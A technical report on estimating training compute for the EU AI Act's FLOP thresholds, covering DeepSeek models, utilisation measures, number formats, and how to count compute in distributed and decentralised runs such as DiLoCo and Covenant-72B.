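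Attention alone might bring the total above 10^25 FLOP. V4 uses a compressed form of attention, so the n/12d rule doesn't apply, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives the dimensions needed for a rough calculation. At the initial sequence length of 4,000 tokens, attention would take about 6 billion operations per token in the forward pass, compared with 98 billion for the active parameters. Adding 6% brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual addition at that stage was probably smaller, because DeepSeek prevented tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. But it later extended the sequences to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million tokens, and attention takes more operations per token at those lengths. V4-Pro therefore probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP on a full count, though the published figures are too rough to confirm this.

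The later general release has 1.7 trillion parameters in total, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The total doesn't affect the calculation as long as 49 billion are active.

Outsiders can make such estimates only if the developer publishes both inputs. In its public technical documentation for V4, DeepSeek (2026) lists the parameters but not the training tokens, chip-hours or compute. The token counts come from the research paper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a list of models above 10^25 FLOP, infers compute from benchmark results when developers don't report the details.

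### Frozen and reused parameters

Developers often fine-tune a model by changing only some of its parameters and freezing the rest. A frozen parameter is still used in the forward pass, and usually in the half of the backward pass that carries the error to earlier layers. The software skips only the calculation of the parameter's update, so a frozen parameter requires four operations per token instead of six. If T is the number of trainable parameters, the total is (4P + 2T) · D.

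Erben and colleagues give this formula in an annex, but they call the trainable parameters "active", a word they also use for the parameters that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Confusing the two can make the result badly wrong, because a model can use all its parameters for every token while training only 1% of them.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a dense model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Training all the parameters takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Training only one billion of them, spread through all the layers, takes about 4 × 10^23. The saving is larger if all the trainable parameters are in the last layers, because the backward pass can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. With 10 billion trainable parameters at the end of the network, the other 90 billion take only two operations each per token, and the total falls to 2.4 × 10^23.

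Some image models apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so assuming six operations per parameter per image would greatly underestimate their training compute. The Commission therefore started from the reported chip-hours for the image generator among its reference models.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The hardware-based approach also has a short formula:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the chips differ, it uses a weighted average of their peak speeds.

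N and L are usually in the developer's billing or scheduling records, and H is in the manufacturer's data sheet. U is harder to determine. Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues say U is usually 20% to 60% for language models. Interruptions to training seem to lower U less than these delays do. Hardware failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues put the resulting loss of utilisation at only about 1%.

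A provider near the threshold can't rely on a number from the middle of this range. If it assumes 40% utilisation and the true value is 20% or 60%, the actual compute is 50% lower or higher than its estimate. Before training, the provider can measure utilisation in short test runs on the planned cluster. Afterwards, it can use the speed recorded during the run.

Even a measured utilisation figure can mislead, because engineers use "utilisation" for several different things. The next table is based on 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed they would perform 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. The percentages in the table are invented but realistic.

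| Measure | Meaning | Value | Resulting estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model FLOP utilisation | Operations that the model's training requires, as a share of peak | 36% | 9.2 × 10^24 |
| Hardware FLOP utilisation | All operations that the chips perform, as a share of peak | 48% | 1.23 × 10^25 |
| Busy time | Share of the time in which the chips run any program at all | 95% | 2.4 × 10^25 |

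The difference between 36% and 48% comes from recomputed activations, which the Commission leaves out of the count. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and hardware FLOP utilisation includes all eight. A provider that uses hardware FLOP utilisation would report a total above the threshold for a model that is below it.

Busy time is an even worse measure of U, because a chip can count as busy all day while spending most of that time waiting for data. Common monitoring tools report busy time as "GPU utilisation", the same term the Commission uses for U, but the formula makes sense only if U is a share of peak speed.

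Model FLOP utilisation is the right measure for the AI Act, but the way developers normally calculate it makes the hardware estimate depend on the model estimate. They multiply the number of tokens processed per second by 6 · P, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. When they put the result back into N · L · H · U, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 · P · D. The two estimates then agree automatically, even if P is wrong. Using one to check the other requires an independent measurement of speed, such as a count of operations from the chips themselves, with recomputation taken out.

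### Number formats

Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can reach 10^25 FLOP in about half the time on the same chips.

Giving an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one would make the total a worse guide to what a model can do, because Erben and colleagues find that precision makes only a marginal difference to capability when models use the same number of operations. Engineers sometimes use weighted units. DeepSeek, for example, compares the computation its models need to produce a token in "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", where FP8 is an 8-bit format. A provider that keeps its training records in such a unit has to convert them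 back to unweighted operations.

In the hardware formula, H and U have to refer to the same number format. If a developer measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak but enters the 16-bit peak for H, its estimate is half the correct value. The headline speeds on Nvidia's H100 data sheet also assume that half the parameters in each small block are zero, which allows the chip to skip them. Ordinary training doesn't set these parameters to zero, so the usable peak is half the headline figure.

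Many runs mix number formats, using 8-bit numbers for most of the work and longer ones for sensitive steps. For these runs, Erben and colleagues would use the hardware's peak speed in the shortest format, accepting that this may overestimate the total.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3 against its chip-hours

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for export to China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in the formats that matter here. Running at peak 8-bit speed for that many hours, the chips would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure of 6.0 × 10^25, mistakenly calculated from all 671 billion parameters, must be wrong because it would require the chips to run at more than three times their peak speed.

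Hardware-based estimates are less useful for finding the right figure. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8-bit format. The hardware's 8-bit peak and the Commission's usual assumption of 50% utilisation give an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost three times the 3.3 × 10^24 calculated from the model's active parameters. At 60% utilisation, which is still within the usual range, the estimate would be 1.14 × 10^25, above the threshold of 10^25. The 16-bit peak at 50% utilisation would give 4.7 × 10^24.

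The estimate from active parameters is much more reliable because DeepSeek published both of its inputs, while the hardware estimate depends on a guess about utilisation. A total of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies that V3's training ran at about 17% of the chips' 8-bit peak, or 35% of their 16-bit peak. Such low utilisation is plausible for this model because moving tokens between experts on different chips takes time, some steps used formats longer than 8 bits, and 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit, so the chips wait for data more often.

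### The Commission's Model H

A similar guess probably led the Commission itself to a figure about ten times too high. It assumed 50% utilisation for Model H, the example with one billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours, and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the highest total among the eight reference models.

A model with one billion parameters would need about 108 trillion training tokens for 6 · P · D to give the same result. The largest dataset among the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion tokens.

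The Commission doesn't name the model, but its size and chip-hours match those on Meta's model card for Llama 3.2 1B. That model has 1.23 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B and the chips did nothing but these forward and backward passes, they ran at 5% of their peak speed.

Part of the explanation may be that large chips run less efficiently on small models, since each chip has less arithmetic to do between exchanges of data. The hours may also include other work. Meta made the model by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it using outputs from the 8B and 70B versions. Running the 8B model over all 9 trillion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as training the small model. Running the 70B model over all of them would take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the most the chips could have done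 in 370,000 hours at full speed. Meta must therefore have used the 70B model on only part of the data, or left some of that work out of the reported hours.

The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers only parameter updates, so the teachers' forward passes don't count towards it. Model H is far above this threshold on the Commission's estimate but below it on the estimate from parameters and tokens, so the choice of estimate determines whether the criterion indicates a general-purpose model. Correcting the figure for Model H probably wouldn't undermine the criterion itself, because six of the other seven reference models are still at or above 10^23. But the case shows that assuming 50% utilisation can be a very unreliable way for a provider to estimate a small model's compute.

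### The 30% margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30%. It allows this margin because providers may have to estimate the total before training ends. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The 30% is a share of the reported estimate, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is saying that the true total is between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The margin doesn't raise the threshold from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25. If the estimate is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and about 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

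Because the margin applies to the overall total, a provider can estimate small items fairly roughly. If it puts fine-tuning at 2% of the total and the true amount is three times as large, the total rises by only 4%. An unmeasured utilisation rate or a wrong parameter count affects the whole estimate, so those inputs deserve most of the work.

### How far the two methods differ

Erben and colleagues base their 20% allowance on an average difference of a factor of 1.4 between the two methods. That average comes from 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information, and the standard deviation is 0.68. A gap of 1.4 is compatible with the Commission's margin, since two estimates can both be within 30% of the truth as long as the higher is no more than 1.86 times the lower. But the gap varies widely between models. A gap of 2.08 is only one standard deviation above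 the average, whereas in earlier work cited by the study the methods differed by a factor of two at most.

The study proposes that providers report both estimates and that the geometric mean, the square root of their product, determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. The geometric mean suits quantities that differ by a factor, because it is the same factor away from each. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25 and the geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so only the ordinary average exceeds the threshold. The study is inconsistent, however, because its annex asks for the harmonic mean, which would be 9.3 × 10^24 in this example.

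Averaging the two estimates helps when both have random errors of similar size, but it works poorly when one contains an identifiable mistake. For Model H, the geometric mean is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is three times too high if the estimate from parameters and tokens is right. For DeepSeek-V3, averaging would bring back much of the error caused by assuming 50% utilisation.

The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and a provider can rely on a single method. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. But it can't separate the computation that counts from an evaluation or a failed experiment on the same chips, and it misses work done on another company's hardware. Because the Commission's list of inclusions and exclusions is long, most providers will need to calculate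 each item from parameters and tokens. Chip-hours then give a useful upper limit, and if the two figures are far apart, the provider should find out why before reporting either.

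## How one model is trained across many sites

The formula 6 · P · D gives the same result wherever the chips are. Until recently, the chips were nearly always in one place, because ordinary training depends on very fast connections between them. Newer methods need far less communication, so a company can combine several data centres for one run, and people who have never met can train a model together over the internet.

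### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Large training runs use data parallelism, which splits each batch of data among identical copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica runs the forward and backward passes on its share to compute a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how the error would respond to a change in that parameter. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical.

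For a model with 10 billion parameters, one gradient in 16-bit numbers takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second (Gbit/s) would take 160 seconds, while computing the whole step might take less than a second. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated how fast the links between sites would have to be to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. They found that a model of this size would need about 222 Gbit/s and one like Llama 3.1 405B would need 324 Gbit/s, which is hundreds of times faster than a good home connection.

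### DiLoCo step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets replicas train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a procedure that repeats the following round:

1. Every replica starts from the same parameters, θ, and has its own part of the training data.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps in the ordinary way and ends with its own parameters, θᵢ.
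3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ, and sends this difference to the others or to a central server.
4. The replicas or the server average the differences to get Δ.
5. An "outer" update changes θ using Δ, and every replica receives the result as its new starting point.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. Subtracting that from 1.00 gives 0.92, the plain average of the two replicas' values. DiLoCo's outer update also uses momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, the update takes it below 0.92. Plain averaging performed poorly in DiLoCo's experiments.

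The main experiment started from a model with 150 million parameters that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Eight replicas of it then trained for 64,000 more steps, exchanging differences every 500 steps. DiLoCo reached a final perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, of 15.02. Data parallelism with the same compute and training time reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Ordinary training with the same compute reached 14.72, but it took eight times as long because it ran eight times as many small steps in sequence.

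Longer gaps between exchanges did surprisingly little harm. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

### Reducing the remaining traffic

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but each exchange still covers the whole model at once, and the replicas wait for it to finish. In the simulation by Charles and colleagues, exchanging every 100 steps cuts traffic for the 405-billion-parameter model by a factor of 100, but the link speed needed to keep the chips busy 95% of the time falls only by a factor of about ten, to 34 Gbit/s.

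*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes three changes that reduce the link speed needed between replicas. The replicas exchange a few layers at a time on a rotating schedule, which spreads out the traffic. They continue training while the data travels and merge the result into their parameters a few steps later. They also send each number in a 4-bit format. In a simulation of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, the required link speed fell to between 1 and 5 Gbit/s. Larger models did not need faster links, because their longer steps leave more time for the transfer. Quality was tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, mostly with two replicas.

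SparseLoCo, a later method, sends only the largest differences. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each replica divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 and sends a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position for each of the 64 largest in a block. A block then takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 differences as 32-bit numbers, so the update shrinks by a factor of 146.

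In a technique called error feedback, the replica stores everything it didn't send, reduces it by 5%, and adds it to the next round's differences. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction accumulate until they are large enough to send.

These methods change what replicas send to each other but not the forward and backward passes, so they hardly affect the number of FLOP per token.

### Replicas that do not wait for each other

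In all the methods described so far, a round ends only when every replica has finished, so one broken or slow site holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that removes this dependence. A central program called the syncer holds the shared parameters and collects updates from whichever replicas are ready. It can proceed with an update from just one replica, but waits briefly for more when there is time to spare. It gives more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens since the last exchange, and none to a failed replica until that replica has copied the current state from another and rejoined.

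The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight replicas, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can drop failed chips and continue. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used only around a thousand chips. A model with 5 billion parameters trained under these conditions averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 69.7% for ordinary training.

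Decoupling also lets a developer add chips temporarily. In a test that held total FLOP fixed, raising the number of replicas from four to sixteen for parts of the run shortened training by 38% and left benchmark results about the same. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* also relaxes the procedure, by letting replicas agree only approximately after an exchange. Models of up to about a billion parameters trained about as well this way as with DiLoCo.

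### Models too large for one site

DiLoCo and its successors require every site to hold a complete copy of the model. Ordinary training stores about three numbers per parameter, which takes 864 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters in a 32-bit format, and DiLoCo stores more. Participants in Covenant-72B were therefore each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data-centre hardware.

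People with a single consumer graphics card can take part only if the software splits the model among participants. In pipeline parallelism, each participant's computer holds a few consecutive layers. It receives intermediate results from the previous participant, runs them through its layers and passes the output on. In the backward pass, error signals travel in the opposite direction.

Participants can't delay this traffic for hundreds of steps, because the next participant needs it to continue. In a model that represents each token with 8,192 numbers, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produces about 34 megabytes at every boundary between participants. Uploading that at 110 megabits per second (Mbit/s) takes about 2.4 seconds, and the backward pass sends the same amount back.

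*Agora* (2026) reduces this traffic about a hundredfold by restricting the intermediate results to a form that takes far fewer numbers to describe. The project trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 330 contributed machines in 40 days. Most had consumer graphics cards, and the operators added a few machines of their own. The training error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

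*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes giving each group of layers its own training objective, so that no error signal has to pass between groups. The paper, which comes from Toth and Oprisa's company, reports a prediction error of 1.36 on a small text dataset, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary training. The models were tiny, so it's unclear whether the approach would work for a large language model.

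### Distributed and decentralised training

Distributed and decentralised training both use these methods. In distributed training, one developer controls or rents all the sites, while in decentralised training, many independent parties contribute the hardware, usually over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separate terms in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* because policy debates often confuse the two. Their definition of decentralised training also requires that nobody coordinates the run centrally, but they noted that no existing protocol had fully achieved this. A definition based on who supplies the hardware fits actual runs better.

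Sources use "decentralized" differently. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies it to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which would be distributed training in this report's terms.

Laboratories distribute training runs across sites mainly because of the electricity they need. By 2025, the largest runs needed well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, but neither company has published how far apart the data centres were.

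Such companies can also use dedicated fibre-optic cables, which may be fast enough for the replicas to average gradients at every step. A run across several data centres therefore doesn't necessarily involve DiLoCo or any loss of quality. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with Decoupled DiLoCo, a low-communication method, over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

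### How an open network admits and checks contributors

Some decentralised runs are limited to approved participants, but the Covenant-72B run was open to anyone with suitable hardware who registered on Bittensor, a blockchain whose users contribute computing power to AI projects. In each round, participants trained for about 20 minutes on data assigned to them and uploaded their compressed updates to cloud storage. A validator selected up to 20 updates, and every participant downloaded and applied them, so they all had the same model again.

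The validator used a system called Gauntlet, which also rewards participants for their work. Gauntlet tests a sample of the updates by measuring the model's error before and after applying each one, on a small amount of data assigned to the participant and a small amount of other data. An update that reduces the error more on the other data gets a negative score, because the participant may have copied someone else's update instead of training on its assigned data.

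Gauntlet runs quicker checks on every participant, such as whether they are online and working from the current version of the model. Because a test on so little data is noisy, it also keeps a ranking that builds up over many rounds. It scales updates relative to their median size so that one abnormally large update can't dominate the average.

These checks measure whether an update improves predictions on the test data. They would probably miss an update that improves predictions but also plants a hidden behaviour in the model.

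The network keeps more participants active than it needs because some leave. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 contributed to the model. About three in ten updates went unused although participants had done the computation for them, which complicates counting the run's compute. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. When fewer took part than planned, the organisers adjusted the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens. An open network can therefore still have an operator who makes the main decisions.

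Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges added only 70 seconds to each 20-minute round, with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s and uploads to 110 Mbit/s. These figures are hard to reconcile, because each update is still about 2 gigabytes after compression, and downloading 19 of them at 500 Mbit/s would take about ten minutes. The participants may have had faster connections, or the limits may have applied to each chip. Either way, the result is weak evidence that a model of this size could train efficiently over home connections.

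### Reinforcement learning with outside contributors

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide among contributors than pre-training because the contributors never have to exchange gradients. They can use a recent copy of the model to generate rollouts and send the text to a central trainer, which scores the rollouts, updates the parameters and occasionally sends out new weights. A 10,000-token rollout takes up only tens of kilobytes, although a new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model in 16-bit numbers is 64 gigabytes.

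Some rollouts will come from weights that are a few updates old, so the training method has to tolerate this. The trainer also has to check that contributors used the right model. It can do this by running the finished text through that model once and seeing whether the probabilities fit, which is much faster than generating the text again token by token.

Contributors can supply most of the compute in this arrangement, since generating many rollouts can take more FLOP than training on a selected few.

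Prime Intellect, a US start-up, used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results suggesting that INTELLECT-2 performs worse than the model it started from. They are unsure whether this is due to the decentralised procedure or to a more general flaw in this kind of post-training.

### The cost in quality per FLOP

Slow connections leave chips idle, which lengthens training but adds no FLOP. Training replicas separately can also make the model worse for the same number of FLOP. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models with DiLoCo and with ordinary data parallelism on the same number of tokens, usually 20 per parameter. The DiLoCo replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. The next table gives the difference in loss, which is the prediction error on unseen text. A negative number means that DiLoCo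 did better.

| Replicas | 2.4 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.4% | −0.22% | −0.19% |
| 2 | −0.1% | −0.18% | −0.19% |
| 4 | +0.3% | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| 8 | +1.1% | Not reported | Not reported |

Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 · N · 20N = 120N² FLOP. In the study's fitted curve for four replicas, loss is inversely proportional to N^0.0992, and therefore to about the twentieth root of compute. Making up a 0.29% difference in loss then takes about 6% more FLOP. The same calculation for eight replicas and 2.4 billion parameters gives about 23% more FLOP.

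DiLoCo's outer update slightly improves the model even with a single replica, where it saves no communication, so a developer with one large data centre could use it too. Compared with centralised training that uses this update, four replicas need about 10% more FLOP at 10 billion parameters, while two need no measurable extra.

The study concludes that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. Its experiments support this up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the evidence beyond that is mixed. The fitted curves predict that DiLoCo with four replicas should slightly outperform data parallelism at 10 billion parameters, whereas the actual run did slightly worse. This doesn't refute the trend, because the differences are small and the researchers predicted the training settings for the larger models instead of tuning them, but it does make extrapolating to models a hundred times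 larger risky.

More replicas are a bigger concern for decentralised training, where 20 or more participants may each run one. In the original DiLoCo experiments by Douillard and colleagues, going from 16 to 64 replicas quadrupled the compute but left perplexity almost unchanged, moving it from 14.91 to 14.96. The model was small, and a larger one might have made better use of the extra data. Still, adding participants can raise a run's FLOP total much faster than its capability.

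### Decentralised runs so far

The next table lists the main decentralised runs with published figures. The FLOP totals are calculated as 6 · P · D and cover pre-training only. The inputs for INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Pluralis-8B come from *Agora*.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
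| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved machines with 112 H100 chips | 6.0 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 per round, at least 70 in total | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed machines | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
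| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion | Post-training only | Outside contributors generate rollouts | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Consilience and Covenant-72B exceed the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, while INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it. Total training compute does not reliably predict how well these models perform. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% with about a fifth of the compute.

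Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023 that took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, below Llama 2 70B's 84.3%. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralised training, but the scores do show that an open network can produce a working model of this size.

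The table excludes laboratories' own runs across several data centres because one company controls all the hardware in each run. Google and OpenAI also haven't published the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute totals for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4.5.

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest decentralised pre-training run to date. Pluralis-8B came later but used about a twentieth of the compute. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP. Attention and the later fine-tuning add around 3% to its total. At eight chips per participant, an average round used the work of about 135 chips, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example of a three-week run to 10^25 FLOP.

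## Counting a run spread over many sites

The AI Act's threshold applies to a model, so the provider has to add up all the compute that went into it, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. The European Commission's guidelines have no separate method for runs across several sites. The formulas based on tokens and on chip-hours still work, but someone has to collect their inputs from many logs, and some of the work recorded there never reaches the finished model. The natural choice to collect them is the coordinator, the company or group that assigns work to the sites, whether or not it is also the provider.

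### The procedure

A coordinator can do the count in seven steps:

1. Fix the model and the period. The period starts with the earliest work that counts, such as generating synthetic data, and runs at least until the model's release.
2. List every site that did some of this work, with its owner, its chips, and the dates on which they joined and left.
3. Add up the tokens that all the replicas processed, and calculate the training compute from the total.
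4. Calculate a hardware total for each site, starting a new period whenever the number of chips changes.
5. Add up the hardware totals.
6. Compare the sum with the figure from the tokens, and find the reason for any large gap.
7. Write down the method, the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Synthetic data and reinforcement-learning rollouts need their own entries, because generating a token takes about two operations per parameter instead of six.

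Before an open run starts, nobody knows which machines will join, so a compute forecast based on hardware is close to guesswork. The planned number of tokens is a better basis, because organisers can keep to it even if fewer participants join than expected, as happened in the Covenant-72B run.

### Which sites trained the same model

Different sites sometimes train different parts of a system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an association of large AI developers, treats a combination of models as one model if its parts have had at least some training together, and counts all the compute used to train those parts. If one site trains a language model, another trains an image encoder, and a third connects the two and trains them further, the total includes the compute from all three sites. A chat model and a safety filter that never trained together count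 as two models, even if a product always runs both.

Erben and colleagues would also add up the compute of separately trained components that a developer combines only after training. The Commission's rule on reused weights supports this approach, since the components' weights end up in the finished model. Erben and colleagues would not do this for an ensemble, in which software sends each question to one of several separate models or picks the best of their answers.

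Sites may also share the pre-training of a model and then fine-tune different versions. Each version's total should probably include the shared pre-training plus its own later compute, because the general rule is that compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities, and fine-tuning one version contributes nothing to another that never receives its weights or data. The threshold would then apply if any version's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines could also be read as adding together the compute for all versions, since they treat any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

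Splitting the work among companies does not reduce the total. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, to stop partners from dividing a model's compute between them. They note that detailed standards will still have to deal with crowdsourced and federated development. This gap matters less for the count than for deciding who is responsible, because the Act attaches the total to the model.

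A developer could also split a run over time by publishing a half-trained model and continuing from the public weights. Casper and colleagues would generally exempt compute used to create free, open resources. To close this loophole, they suggest counting the compute behind anything the same developer released recently, for example within six months before the new project began. The Commission's rule on reused weights has no exemption for open weights and no time limit, so a developer that continues its own published model must include the earlier compute.

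### Adding tokens across replicas

Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters as 16 replicas, each of which processes 1.5 trillion tokens. Together they process 24 trillion tokens, so the total is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The unrounded figure is 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. One replica's log shows only 1.5 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the replicas are at 16 different sites, each site can accurately report using about 6% of the threshold.

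Each replica's compute counts in full, even though the replicas are averaged into one model. Its forward and backward passes help determine the new shared parameters, so they directly contribute to parameter updates. Ordinary data parallelism averages the replicas' gradients at every step, and developers count all the tokens in the batch, not one replica's share. The same reasoning applies to low-communication training, which does the averaging less often.

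The averaging adds negligible compute. Adding up 16 sets of 70 billion differences takes about 1.1 × 10^12 operations, so 10,000 exchanges would add only about a billionth of the total. The Frontier Model Forum considers approximations valid if together they change the total by less than 5%, and leaving out the averaging changes it by far less than that.

Adding replicas can improve a model much less than the extra compute suggests, as happened in the original DiLoCo experiments when the number of replicas rose from 16 to 64. A provider can cite this as evidence when it contests the presumption of high-impact capabilities, but the added replicas' compute still counts because their updates went into the model.

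Multiplying one replica's logged total by 16 works only if all the replicas processed the same number of tokens. In methods where replicas don't wait for each other, faster sites process more data, and the number of replicas can change during the run. The coordinator should therefore add up the logs from all the replicas, after checking whether "tokens processed" in each log refers to one replica or to the whole run.

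### Counting shared work only once

The guidelines require a provider that averages model weights to include the compute that trained them. Low-communication training averages weights at every exchange, so a careless reading of this rule can count the same compute more than once. At the end of the final round, each of the 16 replicas in the example reflects nearly all the training so far, including the other replicas' work. Adding up the full history of all 16 would give about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 times the true total.

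Erben and colleagues advise counting shared training only once when models are merged, and the same rule solves this problem. The compute unique to each replica is what it has done since the last exchange. Adding this up over all replicas and rounds gives 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP again. When a machine joins halfway through, copying the current weights to it adds nothing to the count, because the total already includes the compute used to train them.

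Token counts can be added across complete copies of the model, but not always across participants. In pipeline parallelism, several participants share one copy, and every token passes through all of them. Suppose ten participants each hold 7 billion of a model's 70 billion parameters and together process 1.5 trillion tokens. Each participant logs 1.5 trillion tokens, but the compute for the whole run is only 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the ten logs and using the full parameter count would give 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times too much. To avoid this, the coordinator can count each copy's tokens once, or multiply each participant's tokens by the parameters that participant holds and add the results.

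Hardware lists can contain duplicates too. A cloud company and the customer renting its chips may both report those chips, or one contributor may register the same machine under two accounts. Recording each machine's owner and operator makes such duplicates easier to find.

### Adding up different kinds of hardware

The next example combines a modern data centre, an older one and contributors' graphics cards. Peak speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, and the utilisation figures leave out recomputed activations.

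| Site | Chips | Peak speed per chip | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site A | 4,000 | 989 | 60 | 40% | 8.20 × 10^24 |
| Site B | 6,000 | 312 | 30 | 30% | 1.46 × 10^24 |
| Contributors | 2,000 | 165 | 20 | 20% | 0.11 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | **12,000** | | | | **9.77 × 10^24** |

Site A's compute is 4,000 chips × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.184 million seconds × 0.4. The contributors own a sixth of the chips but supply only a little over 1% of the compute, because their chips are slower, run for less time and have lower utilisation.

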